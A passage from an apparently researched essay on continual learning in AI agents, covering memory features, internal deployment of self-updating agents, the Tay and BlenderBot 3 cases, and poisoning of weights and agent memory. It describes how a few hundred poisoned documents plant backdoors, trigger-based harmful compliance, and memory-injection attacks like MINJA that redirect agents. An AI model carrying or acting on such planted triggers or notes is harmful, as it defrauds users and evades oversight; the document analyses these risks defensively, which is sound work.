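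Patel finds this very implausible. Researchers have worked on the problem for most of a century, and he doubts that automated researchers could solve it without the learning abilities of a child. The commenter replies that automated researchers only have to speed up ordinary research by writing code, analysing results and suggesting experiments. That seems a fair answer if the solution requires trying many variations, but it is less convincing if the solution requires a new idea, because nobody knows how many experiments it would take to find one.

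Agents might also reach the threshold without a new method of learning. The commenter imagines a large group of agents that talks to customers, notices that it lacks some skill, builds practice tasks, and trains on them. Developers' staff already do all these steps, so the group could take them over one at a time. *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (2026) sets up a test of one ingredient, in which agents work through a series of machine-learning experiments and researchers measure whether earlier projects improve later ones.

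### An early warning

Vladimir Nesov, who writes about AI on LessWrong, thinks an early form of continual learning could alert the world before the worst danger arrives. In his view, training on vast amounts of text gives a model broad but shallow ability, while reinforcement learning gives it deep ability in skills that developers choose by hand. Early continual learning might let agents adapt to their jobs only at the shallow level. The public and politicians would notice because these agents would be worth much more to employers and would displace more workers, but the agents wouldn't be much closer to overpowering humanity. He makes an exception for agents that could run reinforcement learning on themselves to add whatever skill they lacked. The group of agents that trains itself would come close to having this ability.

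Other LessWrong users weren't convinced. One thought that even this kind of learning could let agents work on much longer tasks, which would be dangerous in itself. Another expected that public concern about AI would lead to laws that protect jobs but do little to prevent a catastrophe.

The value of such a warning also depends on how long it lasts. Patel's gap of 5 to 10 years between a weak version and a human-like one would give governments time to react. In *AI 2027*, the gap between weekly updates and the better method lasts months.

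### The forecasts for 2026

Two people at Anthropic were more optimistic than Patel. According to Transformer, chief executive Dario Amodei said in August 2025 that the company had some evidence that continual learning was less difficult than it seemed. Sholto Douglas predicted that it would be solved "in a satisfying way" in 2026.

Amodei gave no date, so results from 2026 can't prove him wrong. Douglas's forecast looks wrong by any ordinary meaning of "solved". The best gain on *Continual Learning Bench* was about a quarter of what was possible. The *Continual Learning Exam*, released in October, tested Anthropic's own Opus 5 with fixed weights, and the model cleared fewer than half the levels. That exam doesn't isolate learning, but a model that learned as well as a good employee should have done better with five connected assignments and feedback on its mistakes.

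Public results on continual learning don't cover the newest models. In late November, Snorkel AI's continual learning leaderboard still listed only 12 systems, none newer than Opus 4.7, although the same page gave results for Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.2 Astra on other benchmarks. Those models might learn considerably better, and a developer could have an unreleased system that does, but nobody had shown this publicly by December 2026.

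Patel's prediction for the same year was easier to meet, because it required only a product that counted as progress. Cursor's Composer, which is regularly retrained, arguably qualifies, and some memory features that developers have added to their agents might too.

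## What does the release of memory features so far show?

Companies have released memory features in small public steps, at least for memory stored as text. ChatGPT's memory took more than two years to go from a list of short notes to a profile that updates automatically, and paying users usually got each improvement first. This supports the view that on-the-job learning will arrive gradually. It is weaker evidence about changes to a model's weights, which can reach every user in a day, and weaker still about what developers use internally before they announce anything.

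### From a remark to a note

Suppose the wholesaler's manager also uses ChatGPT to write to suppliers, and mentions that she likes letters to fit on one page. A typical memory feature handles this in four steps:

1. The software extracts the preference from the conversation.
2. It stores the preference as text, outside the model.
3. When she starts a new conversation, it retrieves the stored text that seems relevant.
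4. It inserts that text into the context window, and the model writes a one-page letter without a reminder.

The first version of ChatGPT's memory was very simple. Willison (2024), a software developer, found that OpenAI had given the model a tool called "bio", and whatever the model wrote to it appeared in its context window in later conversations. Transformer describes Claude's memory as a separate database that the model can consult much like an attached file. It compares this to the film *Memento*, whose hero can't form new memories and tattoos clues on himself.

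None of these features changes the model's weights, and they mostly affect what the assistant knows about the user. *Dreaming*, OpenAI's account of its 2026 memory system, gives the example of someone who asks what to buy for automatic flash control in underwater photography. Without memory, ChatGPT produces a general shopping list and leaves the user to check what fits. With memory, it names the user's camera, housing and flashes and recommends a particular trigger. The model could search shops and compare specifications in both cases. Memory added only the details of the equipment, which the user could have typed in a sentence.

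That limits how much such a feature adds to the danger from AI. Knowing a lot about the manager might help a model persuade or deceive her, but it wouldn't help the model break into a computer system.

### ChatGPT's memory from 2024 to 2026

OpenAI's announcements give these main steps:

| Date | What ChatGPT could draw on | Who got it first | What users could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | Short saved notes | A small share of free and Plus users | View or delete notes, or turn memory off |
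| April 2025 | Saved notes and all past chats | Plus and Pro subscribers | Turn off either source |
| May 2026 | Also saved files and a connected Gmail account | Plus and Pro subscribers on the web | See and correct sources behind an answer |
| June 2026 | A profile that updates in the background | Plus and Pro subscribers in the US | Edit a summary, or go back to saved notes |
| August 2026 | Activity in chosen Mac apps and websites | Pro, Business and Enterprise users outside Europe | Turn it on, pause it, or delete items |

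Computer History, the feature in the last row, is off by default. The earlier features seem to have been on by default, since OpenAI explained how to turn memory off. When ChatGPT began to use past chats in 2025, people who had already opted out of memory stayed opted out.

OpenAI's *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT* (2024) describes the original test, in which users could ask ChatGPT to remember something or let it pick up details itself. OpenAI tried to steer it away from storing sensitive facts, such as health details, without being asked. In spring 2024, according to VentureBeat, the company extended memory to all Plus subscribers outside Europe and South Korea. Memory became generally available to free users in September, along with a notice that appeared whenever ChatGPT saved something.

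ChatGPT wrote saved notes only during a conversation, usually after a strong cue such as "remember that", and the notes then went out of date. The 2025 version added a background process, which OpenAI calls dreaming, that goes through past chats and writes memories from them. The 2026 version relies on this process alone. If a memory says that the user is going to Singapore in July, for example, it is updated after the trip to say that the user went. The Decoder describes the result as a prose profile with categories such as work, hobbies and travel, rather than a list of facts.

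Each version has also spread faster than the last. The 2024 version took nearly seven months to get from its first test to free users in general. The 2025 version reached free users in just under eight weeks, though in a lighter form with only short-term continuity. For the June 2026 version, OpenAI planned to reach free users within weeks. Computer History reached Pro users in Europe a week after its launch elsewhere.

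The wait was at least partly due to cost. OpenAI says it could begin offering the 2026 system to free users because it had cut the computing power needed to serve them about fivefold. The slow release is therefore only limited evidence of caution, and a cheaper form of learning might spread much faster.

### Better recall, less to read

OpenAI tested whether ChatGPT could recall facts about a user, follow the user's preferences, and take account of the passage of time. The Decoder and Neowin's *OpenAI is rolling out a major upgrade to ChatGPT memory* (2026) report these success rates:

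| Test | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recalling facts | 41.5% | 67.9% | 82.8% |
| Following preferences | 31.4% | 55.3% | 71.3% |
| Staying accurate over time | Not reported | 52.2% | 75.1% |

On these tests, the first version of dreaming and the next one cut failures by similar proportions. Failures of recall fell from 58.5% to 32.1% and then to 17.2%, or about 45% each time, and failures to follow preferences fell by about 35% each time. OpenAI says the first version helped to create a "step-function improvement" in personalisation, but these results look like steady progress, although it is hard to establish a trend from three points.

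OpenAI designed and ran the tests itself. ChatGPT's underlying models may also have improved over the same period, so memory may not explain all of the gains. The tests cover matters like a user's camera or diet, so an assistant could get full marks without becoming any better at work such as bookkeeping.

As ChatGPT's memory has become more automatic, users have found it harder to see everything it affects. In 2024 they could read the saved notes one by one. The 2026 summary covers the highlights, and OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* warn that the sources listed for an answer may not include every factor that shaped it. Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT's new memory builds a profile of you on its own* makes the same complaint in its headline. Deleting a memory can also take more than one step. If users erase the profile and turn memory off, their old chats remain, and ChatGPT may write new memories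 from those chats if they turn memory back on. Lessons stored as text are easier to check than lessons stored in weights, but users still may not be able to see all of what is stored.

### What agents write down

An agent's notes can affect its abilities more directly than a user profile, because they may explain how to do something. In April 2026, Anthropic released a public test version of memory for Managed Agents, its service for companies that want to run Claude agents without building all the software. Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents* explains that the memories are ordinary files, which the agent reads and edits with the same commands it uses for other files. Several agents can share the same files. For example, a company might let all its agents read its general rules but let each agent change only the notes about its own user.

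A log records which agent and which session produced each note, and developers can restore an earlier version. If the wholesaler's agent saved a faulty rule about keg deposits, someone could trace the rule to the session that produced it and remove it. Developers have no comparable way to find and remove a single lesson from retrained weights.

Anthropic added its own feature, called dreaming, on 6 May 2026 at its Code with Claude developer conference (SiliconANGLE, 2026). A scheduled process reads the records of past sessions and the agents' existing notes. It looks for recurring mistakes, methods that several agents have settled on, and preferences that a team shares, then reorganises the notes. If three accounts agents each misbook one deposit in a week, none of them has seen a pattern, but a process that reads all three records could find it and write a single rule for all of them. Dreaming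 therefore pools what agents learn on a small scale, without any training.

Unlike the simulated practice that Patel calls "dreaming", the OpenAI and Anthropic features only rewrite text.

Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) says developers can let dreaming update the notes automatically or review the changes first. A review gives them a chance to catch a wrong lesson or an attacker's planted text before agents use it. But reviewing takes time, and a firm with hundreds of agents might stop doing it. At launch, dreaming was a research preview, so developers had to request access.

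Anthropic's customers report large gains. Harvey, the legal AI company, found in its own tests that its agents completed about six times as many tasks with dreaming. The online retailer Rakuten says memory cut its agents' first-pass errors by 97%, costs by 27% and delays by 34%. Wisedocs, which checks documents, says memory made verification 30% faster.

Harvey's figure is the closest thing in this record to a jump. A completion rate can't exceed 100%, so a sixfold rise means the agents had been finishing at most about 17% of the tasks. The agents remembered things like workarounds for awkward file types. If an agent keeps failing because it can't open a document, one line of text in its memory might turn most of those failures into successes. The agent would then finish more tasks, even though the model could always have followed that instruction.

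A seller chose to publish these results, without giving the number of tasks or describing the tests. They are far better than the results on *Continual Learning Bench*, where the best system achieved about a quarter of the possible improvement. The difference may be partly because companies give agents much the same work every day, so agents can reuse the lessons they save.

A skill file is a more deliberate way to save a method. It contains instructions for a procedure, and sometimes the programs the procedure needs. In June 2026, OpenAI added Record & Replay to Codex on the Mac, though not initially in the EU, the UK or Switzerland. It lets a user demonstrate a task once and turns the demonstration into a reusable skill. The manager could show an agent how to download the haulier's monthly statement instead of describing every click. Users can also package skills in plugins that other people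 install, so a method that one person recorded can spread without any change to the model.

OpenAI's Dots, always-on agents that could keep track of ongoing work, also gained a way to spend money within about seven weeks of their introduction. OpenAI introduced them on 29 September 2026, offering them gradually to eligible Pro and Business Premium users. A month later, some US users could text their dot, which used the same memory as it did in the ChatGPT app. On 13 November, according to *Nota Keluaran*, the Malay edition of OpenAI's product notes, dots began to get a wallet for making purchases. The user has to check each purchase and approve it with a fingerprint or face scan. Each step was public and limited, but access grew much faster than it had over the first two years of ChatGPT's memory.

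### New weights for everyone, new memory for some

On 5 May 2026, OpenAI announced a new default model for ChatGPT, GPT-5.5 Instant, and better personalisation. Axios' *OpenAI makes default ChatGPT more personal* (2026) reports that the model was rolling out to all users, while the personalisation went first to Plus and Pro subscribers on the web.

Something similar happened in April 2025, when OpenAI began to let ChatGPT use past chats. Paying subscribers started getting the feature on 10 April, and free users got their version in June. The flawed GPT‑4o update rolled out in about a day, two weeks after paying subscribers began getting the new memory.

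The slow release of memory is a poor guide to how quickly a change in weights would spread. Memory requires separate storage and processing for each person and raises privacy questions, while a new set of shared weights replaces the old set and needn't cost more to run. The spread of agents' lessons might resemble the history of ChatGPT's memory if the lessons went into notes, but the GPT‑4o update is the better precedent if developers put them into shared weights.

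The two kinds of learning can also affect each other. OpenAI says it may use people's conversations and memories to improve its models for everyone, unless those people opt out or use a business plan. A preference that ChatGPT saves today could therefore slightly influence a later model. This is the usual way for information from many users to reach one set of weights. It is slow, but would be faster if a developer retrained more often.

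Outsiders also can't rely on companies to announce improvements in how well agents learn on the job. Companies publicise memory features because they give people a reason to subscribe, and because users have to know about them to use the controls. If agents learned slightly better with every release, the change might be introduced as quietly as the GPT‑4o update and go unnoticed until employers saw the results.

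Even when a company announces a feature, outsiders can't tell from the date when its own staff began using it. OpenAI's comparison of its memory systems goes from "Dreaming V0" in 2025 to "Dreaming V3" in 2026, which suggests at least two versions in between. Those versions may have stayed inside the company or reached users without an announcement, and the comparison doesn't show which. Not knowing hardly matters for a feature that recalls someone's camera, but it would matter a good deal for an agent that kept changing its own weights.

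### The version that stays inside

*How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, the third post in the LessWrong sequence by Subramani and colleagues, describes how a developer might handle such an agent. They are mainly concerned about unbounded updates, meaning changes that can make an agent arbitrarily different from the version that passed its tests, and they worry most when those changes are also hard to read. They think AI companies are somewhat unlikely to release agents of this kind to the public, especially if agents that learn through readable notes can do most office work. They find it plausible that note-based agents can do so, and another LessWrong writer, HunterJay, argues for this in *Prosaic Continual Learning*.

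In Subramani and colleagues' scenario, the developer keeps the agent with unbounded updates mostly inside the company, though a few trusted partners working on difficult research might also use it. The developer periodically saves a snapshot of the agent, tests it thoroughly and releases it as a direct replacement for the previous one. Customers never use the copy that is still changing. Subramani and colleagues are unsure how likely this scenario is, and they would like more research on whether the risk will come mainly from internal or public use.

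How far the public version lagged behind would depend on the testing and on the speed of learning. Suppose the tests take three weeks and the developer releases a snapshot every 30 days. Each snapshot is 21 days old when customers get it and 51 days old when the next one arrives. If the length of task that agents can complete doubles every four months, the internal agent can by then do tasks about a third longer than the public one. If continual learning cut the doubling time to one month, it could do tasks more than three times as long:

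2^(51/30) ≈ 3.2.

The tests take no more time in the second case, but the delay is much worse for the developer, who therefore has a reason to shorten the tests.

In this scenario, a sudden jump would show first inside the developer, where staff would see the learning as it happened. The public would see a series of upgrades, whose size would depend on how much the agent had learned since the last snapshot. Internal use can be large, since Anthropic had about 30,000 agents working on its main internal platform in August 2026. If those agents began to learn from one another's research, Anthropic could have a large, fast-improving fleet before any customer did.

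Research is also where unbounded updates might be most useful. Subramani and colleagues suggest that notes may suffice for most jobs, while problems such as mathematics or curing cancer might need changes to the weights. They quote Byrnes on the kind of learning that lets people invent a field and then build further fields on it. He doubts that language models can do this. If they can, he expects it to require constant changes to their weights, because centuries of new ideas wouldn't work as text in a context window. He bases this argument on how models struggle with unfamiliar, complicated material, and nobody has tested it over anything close to that timespan. But if he is right about the weights, developers would have the most reason to use the least predictable agents on their own hardest research.

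Competition could end this arrangement. Subramani and colleagues expect open-source developers to release agents with unbounded updates once continual learning is common. Anyone could then run one, regardless of what the leading companies had decided. If those agents were much better than ones with bounded updates, the leading companies might release similar agents to avoid losing customers. The scenario also assumes that regulators don't press companies to keep the gap between internal and public systems small.

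Some public systems already learn from deployment by updating their weights. MetaClaw updates only a small add-on, so it is some way from an agent that can change without limit. Cursor releases snapshots, as in the scenario. Its five-hour cycle leaves time for automatic checks but not for weeks of probing by experts. If each version only has to match the one before it, many small changes could add up to a large one that no single check was designed to find.

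The pressure will depend largely on how well notes work. If an agent with good notes can do nearly everything that a constantly retrained one can, a developer gives up little by keeping the retrained agent in-house. Harvey's result, if it holds up, suggests that notes can help a lot in some kinds of work. If retraining turns out to be far better, a developer that waits three weeks to test each snapshot will be selling an agent that its own staff have already replaced with a much better one.

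## What happens when a deployed system learns from people it cannot trust?

When a system learns from strangers, they can teach it to do what they want, even if that harms its other users. Meta's BlenderBot 3, the best-documented case, improved by learning from the public, but only after paid raters had spent months checking the material. A developer that shortens its tests to keep up with a fast learner would have less time for such checks. Pooling material from many users also offers less protection than one might expect, because the number of bad examples needed to corrupt a model hardly seems to rise as the amount of good material grows.

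### Sixteen hours on Twitter

Microsoft put a chatbot called Tay on Twitter on 23 March 2016. According to its profile, Tay would get "smarter" as more people used it (Reuters, *Microsoft's AI Twitter bot goes dark after racist, sexist tweets*, 2016). One of its developers told BuzzFeed that talking to Tay would make its replies more appropriate (Walker, 2016).

Users soon began sending Tay racist and misogynistic remarks, and within hours it was posting similar ones. Microsoft deleted many of the tweets and took Tay offline after about 16 hours. By then it had tweeted more than 96,000 times, according to The Verge's *Twitter taught Microsoft’s AI chatbot to be a racist asshole* (2016). That is about 100 tweets a minute, far too many for staff to read before they went out.

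eWeek's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants* reports that a Microsoft spokesperson blamed a coordinated effort by some users to abuse Tay's "commenting skills". Two days after the launch, Peter Lee of Microsoft Research apologised in Microsoft's *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016). The company said it would bring Tay back only when it could better anticipate malicious intent. Staff accidentally put Tay online for a short time during testing the following week, but it never returned after that.

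### What Tay learned and what it repeated

Many of Tay's worst tweets required no learning, although people often cite Tay as proof that the public can corrupt a learning system in a day. If a user told Tay to "repeat after me", it tweeted whatever the user wrote next. A program can do this without changing at all, so the repeated text would not affect how it responded to the next user.

flyingpenguin's blog post *Repeat After Me* argues that this feature was a scripted rule left over from ALICE, an older open-source chatbot. According to the post, Russell Thomas, then a doctoral student, confirmed this by working out how Tay behaved. Microsoft hasn't confirmed it, but other parts of Tay do look scripted. A report in the AI Incident Database describes how Tay began giving one of a few almost identical replies to questions about Gamergate, a harassment campaign against women in the video game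 industry.

Some of Tay's offensive tweets weren't copies of users' messages. When a user asked whether the comedian Ricky Gervais was an atheist, Tay replied that he had learned totalitarianism from Hitler. The Verge took this kind of reply as a sign that Tay was learning from some of the abuse. That is possible, but Microsoft had also built Tay from public data, which could have supplied the same phrases before anyone on Twitter spoke to it. Within 15 hours, Tay both called feminism a "cult" and tweeted that it loved feminism, which looks more like recombining phrases than adopting a view.

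Microsoft said that some of Tay's replies were inappropriate "as it learns", so it probably did learn something. Measuring how much would require comparing its answers to the same questions before and after the abuse, and no such comparison is public. Tay is good evidence that strangers will attack a public chatbot within hours and that a large company can be unprepared for it, but much weaker evidence about how quickly an attack can cause lasting changes.

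### A kinder crowd in China

Microsoft had reason to expect a better reception. It had released a similar chatbot, XiaoIce, in China in 2014, and Lee wrote that about 40 million people were using it. Santa Clara University's comparison of the two chatbots describes people turning to XiaoIce after losing a job or a partner, and telling it they loved it. It also quotes the technology journalist Peter Bright, who pointed out that XiaoIce operated in a very different environment from Tay.

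The contrast shows that contact with the public doesn't always end badly. It can't show why the outcomes differed, since the two chatbots also differed in their language, their users and probably their filters. But it suggests that a developer could test a learning system on millions of friendly users and still know little about what hostile ones would do to it.

### BlenderBot 3 and its 353,000 conversations

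Meta released BlenderBot 3 to adults in the United States in August 2022. It was a language model with 175 billion weights that could search the internet and save notes about its users. Meta wanted to improve it with feedback from the public, and had warned that it might make "rude or offensive comments", as Fortune (2022) reported. According to *Meta asked users to test its A.I. chatbot* (Hearing, 2022), within days the chatbot had repeated antisemitic stereotypes and questioned whether Joe Biden was president.

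BlenderBot 3's offensive remarks resembled Tay's, but users hadn't changed the model's weights. *BlenderBot 3* (Shuster, Xu and colleagues, 2022) cites Tay as an example of the danger from hostile users and explains that Meta would train the model in large batches rather than update it online. The remarks must have come from the model's original training, from what it found on the internet, or from what users had told it.

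*Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* (Xu, Ju and colleagues, 2023) describes 353,000 conversations that Meta collected from users who had agreed to share them. About 30% of participants either tried to provoke the model or sent it toxic messages. In those conversations, 2.4% of the model's replies were inappropriate, compared with 0.6% in the others. Hostile users could therefore make the model behave worse within a session, even though the conversation did not change its weights.

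Users could also give any reply a thumbs up or a thumbs down, with a reason. To find out how much to trust these reactions, the researchers paid three people to judge each of several thousand replies and took the majority view.

| User's reaction to a reply | Replies | Share that paid raters judged good |
|---|---|---|
| Thumbs up | 51,338 | 89.7% |
| None | 2,637,942 | 82.5% |
| Thumbs down: other reason | 5,195 | 70.5% |
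| Thumbs down: nonsensical | 26,747 | 53.2% |
| Thumbs down: inappropriate | 2,272 | 45.8% |
| Thumbs down: off topic | 21,584 | 38.4% |

A model that learned directly from the "inappropriate" label would wrongly learn to avoid nearly half of the replies that carried it. Malice doesn't seem to be the main reason for the wrong labels, because 44% were wrong in ordinary conversations and 50% in hostile ones. A thumbs up also adds little information, since raters liked most of the replies that got no reaction.

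Meta still found ways to extract useful information from the reactions. Meta AI's *BlenderBot 3* (2022) describes methods that discard suspicious feedback or give it less weight. The most promising one estimated how trustworthy each user was from their behaviour across conversations. Xu and colleagues then combined users' feedback with the paid raters' judgements to train a new version, BlenderBot 3x. Raters considered 94.4% of its replies good, compared with 85.3% for the original, so the share of bad replies fell by more than 60%.

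BlenderBot 3x is a better precedent than Tay for on-the-job learning, because its weights did change in response to the public and it became both more useful and safer. But the process was slow. The experiments used conversations from August to November 2022, and the results came out in June 2023. Nobody has shown that the same checks would work on a model retrained every five hours, as Cursor can do with its coding model.

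### How strangers become teachers

Poisoning means planting material in what a system learns from to change how it behaves later. Any learner is vulnerable to this to some degree, because whoever supplies its experience helps to shape it. The wholesaler's accounts agent gets most of its instructions from the manager, but it also reads invoices and emails from suppliers. If it learns from everything it reads, anyone with its email address can influence what it learns.

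A harmful lesson can look harmless. Suppose the agent's notes contain the line "This haulier's invoices don't need a second approval." If the manager decided that, the note is correct and saves her time, but if the agent took it from the haulier's own email, it makes fraud easier. The wording is the same in both cases, so a filter can't distinguish them without also checking where the note came from.

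Sometimes the harm comes only from the pattern. A manager who approves one invoice that is £3 too high has made a trivial mistake. But an agent that sees fifty such approvals may conclude that the firm doesn't care about small overcharges, even though someone checking the invoices one at a time would have found little wrong.

Security researchers worry particularly about backdoors, which are learned behaviors that appear only when the system encounters a certain trigger, such as an unusual phrase. A developer could ask such a system thousands of ordinary questions and find nothing wrong.

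### How few documents it takes

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) measured how much planted material it takes to create a backdoor. Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute collaborated on the study. It dealt mainly with pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text from the internet and elsewhere.

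The researchers trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion weights. Larger models were trained on proportionally more text, as is normal. Each model's training text included 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, meant to make it produce gibberish whenever its prompt contained a particular phrase. The researchers used gibberish as a stand-in for worse behaviour because it is fairly harmless and easy to measure.

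The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 on models of every size tested. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest models and 0.00016% for the largest, but the extra clean text did not clearly protect the larger models.

Earlier studies had assumed that an attacker must control a fixed share of the text, such as 0.1%. The largest models trained on 260 billion tokens, and the poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens each, so a 0.1% share would have required

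0.001 × 260,000,000,000 ÷ 1,680 ≈ 155,000 documents.

The actual number was about 600 times smaller. Larger models learn more from each example, which may be why the additional clean text didn't help. Ordinary text also rarely contains the trigger, so training on it probably does little to make a model unlearn the response.

Anthropic cautions that nobody knows whether the pattern holds for much larger models than these, or for more harmful behaviour. It also argues that attackers never had much trouble writing enough documents, and that their main difficulty is getting any particular document into the training text.

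### From pretraining to learning at work

An accounts agent that learned on the job would be much easier to reach, since suppliers send it documents every day. Its training would also resemble fine-tuning more than pretraining. In fine-tuning, a developer trains an existing model further on a smaller set of examples.

Souly and colleagues also tried to use fine-tuning to give Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-3.5 Turbo a backdoor, so that a trigger would make them comply with harmful requests they would otherwise refuse. For Llama, they varied the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000. Success again depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, not on their share of the data. Without the trigger, the poisoned Llama models still refused harmful requests, and they did about as well on standard tests as models trained without the poisoned examples.

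This part of the study applies best to current products, though its training still differs from theirs. The researchers wrote whole examples, including the answers they wanted the model to give. Cursor's users mostly react to what its coding model has written, so a hostile user could reward bad work but couldn't easily dictate the model's answers. That makes the attack harder but still possible, since researchers have also planted backdoors by corrupting human ratings. On-policy self-distillation might be more vulnerable, because the teacher's context would include anything an outsider had sent during the week.

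A backdoor may also fade. In another experiment, the researchers taught a model to switch from English to German after a trigger, then continued training it on clean text. The backdoor slowly weakened, at a rate that depended on how they had mixed in the poisoned examples. A fleet that kept learning would steadily gain clean experience that might wear away old attacks, but it would also keep meeting new ones. The study didn't test whether a backdoor from pretraining would survive a real product's safety training, and earlier research on that question is inconclusive.

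If the number of bad examples matters more than their share, pooling makes an attack more likely to succeed somewhere. Suppose each firm has a one-in-10,000 chance of harbouring someone who is willing and able to supply enough of them. With 100 firms in the pool, the chance that at least one does is about 1%. With 10,000 firms, it is

1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^10,000 ≈ 63%.

The same arithmetic makes a large fleet better at discovering rare kinds of fraud.

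A developer could limit how much any one firm contributes to training. Suppose it accepts at most ten sessions from each firm per round, and an attack takes 250 sessions. A lone attacker would need 25 rounds. If the developer retrains weekly, the attack would take about six months, which gives the developer a fair chance of noticing. If it retrains every five hours, the attack would take a little over five days. An attack on a real agent could take many more or far fewer than 250 sessions, and its effect might fade between rounds, but a limit per round protects less as the rounds get shorter.

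### When the notes are poisoned

If an agent keeps notes, an attacker can target those instead of the model's weights. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) reviews 116 papers published between 2021 and April 2026. Research on attacks that persist in memory between sessions is recent, and the second phase of Chu's search, from May 2025, raised the number of such papers from three to six.

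One of them, presented in 2025, describes an attack called MINJA. The attacker cannot access the agent's memory directly and can only send the agent requests, as any user could. MINJA still planted records in the memory in 98.2% of attempts. This figure measures whether the record was saved. For a record to do harm, the agent would also have to load it later and act on it. Other work that Chu cites found that planted records can redirect what an agent does in later tasks.

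The danger depends heavily on who shares the memory. If each customer's agent keeps its own notes, someone who misleads one agent mostly affects that customer, but if many users' sessions write to the same notes, any of those users can affect the rest.

Chu also lists as a production incident a web document that corrupts an agent's memory and influences its behaviour weeks later in an unrelated session. The survey gives no source for this, so it is safer to treat it as something that could happen. The delay is plausible, though, and would make an attack hard to trace, because by the time the accounts agent skips an approval, nobody may remember the email that taught it to.

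Notes are in one respect easier to corrupt than weights, because a single false line may be enough, but they are much easier to repair. With a log like the one in Anthropic's Managed Agents, the wholesaler could delete the false note about approvals and look for others from the same session. To remove a backdoor from the weights, the developer might have to restore an earlier version of the whole model.

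Pooling notes could weaken this advantage. When Anthropic's "dreaming" feature combines lessons from several agents, a planted line could end up neatly worded and listed among rules that managers had approved. A reviewer would then need to trace each rule back to the sessions it came from, which takes longer than reading the rule.

### What defences cost

Many of the same defences apply to both kinds of poisoning. Developers can filter material before a system learns from it, limit or discount sources they don't trust, wait before using new lessons, and search the updated system for hidden behaviour. They can also narrow what it can learn. For example, users' reactions mainly teach Cursor's Tab model when to make a suggestion, so a saboteur would have trouble teaching it much beyond bad timing.

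Each of these defences also makes learning slower or less complete. Suppose a developer pools a lesson only if agents at 20 different firms have arrived at it independently. This would stop most lone attackers and still let through the rule about pallet deposits. But a warning about a newly forged letterhead might come from just one agent, and the developer would reject it. To the developer, a true warning from a single agent looks much like a lone attacker's lie. Pooling is most useful for lessons that other agents are unlikely to discover for themselves, but those lessons are also the hardest to verify.

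Published research doesn't yet show how well these defences work for agents that remember. Chu sorts attacks and defences into 28 combinations by which part of the agent they involve and how long they take. Seven have no published defence, and researchers have documented attacks in three of them. None of the benchmarks in the survey tests attacks that build up over several sessions. One person did all the sorting, and companies may use defences they haven't published, so the gaps could be smaller than they look.

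### Would the danger slow developers down?

An optimist could argue that the risk of poisoning makes a sudden fleet-wide change less likely, because developers who fear it will filter, delay and limit what their systems learn. Past deployments give this view some support. Microsoft withdrew Tay in less than a day and didn't bring it back. Six years later, with Tay in mind, Meta's researchers chose to train BlenderBot 3 in batches and look for hostile users in the data. Cursor tests each version of its coding model before releasing it.

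Anthropic also argues more generally that poisoning somewhat favours the defender, because the attacker has to choose the poisoned material first and the developer can then inspect both the data and the trained model. This seems right for a model that takes months to train and test, but the advantage depends on the developer having time to inspect them. A five-hour cycle leaves little time for that, and updating after every interaction would leave almost none.

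Shared learning could carry one successful attack to every customer. The results on fine-tuning suggest that honest users' data wouldn't dilute the attack, and new weights can reach a whole service in about a day, as OpenAI's flawed GPT-4o update did without any attacker. Users complained about that update within days, but a backdoor would be harder to notice because it could stay inactive until the attacker used the trigger. By then, ten thousand firms might have given their agents permission to pay suppliers.

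No public case comes close to this. Tay and BlenderBot 3 could embarrass their makers but had no access to anyone's money, and the backdoors that Souly and colleagues planted were in research models. The optimist's examples also come from companies that could easily wait, because Tay and BlenderBot 3 were experiments and neither Microsoft nor Meta was losing customers to a rival whose chatbot learned faster.

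An attack of this kind would need pooled learning and a fast release, but it wouldn't need agents to become much more capable. An accounts agent that can pay invoices could already pay the wrong person. Poisoning could therefore make a fleet suddenly more dangerous even if on-the-job learning stayed weak, a possibility that arguments about breakthroughs tend to omit.

Stronger learning could make the problem worse. Today's training methods need many examples, so an attacker must supply many too. An agent that could learn a rule from a single explanation, as a good employee does, could also learn a false rule from a single lie. Good employees can learn this quickly without being easily fooled because they pay attention to who is talking. A new bookkeeper would take the manager's word about approvals and ignore the haulier's. Meta's method of learning which users to trust is a small step towards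 this, but it judged people by their behaviour over many conversations, so a fraudster could gain its trust by behaving well for months.

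## Do customer data walls and release controls slow a fleet-wide upgrade?

Data walls do a lot to stop one company's lessons from reaching another, but almost nothing to stop a better model from reaching every company. The main protection, data isolation, keeps a customer's data, and anything a system learns from it, away from other customers and from shared training. With isolation, a fraudster who taught the wholesaler's agent to skip approvals would have fooled one firm instead of ten thousand. Release controls, such as staying on an older version, can delay a new model by days or months. Neither isolation nor release controls do much to limit what agents learn inside a single large company.

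### What developers may take from a business

The big suppliers make similar promises to business customers. By default, OpenAI (2026) doesn't train its models on data from its business plans or from its API, which other companies' software uses to access its models. Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform and zero data retention* rules out training or fine-tuning any model on a customer's data without the customer's permission or instruction. Microsoft applies a similar rule to the OpenAI models it hosts, and it gives neither OpenAI nor other customers access to a firm's prompts and outputs. Anthropic's commercial terms once barred it from training on customers' content from paid services, and a later version drops the word "paid".

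A supplier can promise not to train on data and still keep it. According to IntuitionLabs, a consultancy, OpenAI stores records of API use for up to 30 days by default to look for abuse, or longer if the law requires it. An answer on Microsoft Q&A (2026), the company's support forum, gives the same 30 days for OpenAI models on Microsoft's cloud. Some customers negotiate zero retention, but Anthropic requires 30 days' retention for all use of its Mythos-class models, even through other companies' services (lebovic, *Anthropic requires 30 day data retention for Fable and Mythos*). Anthropic says it won't train on this data or use it for anything except safety.

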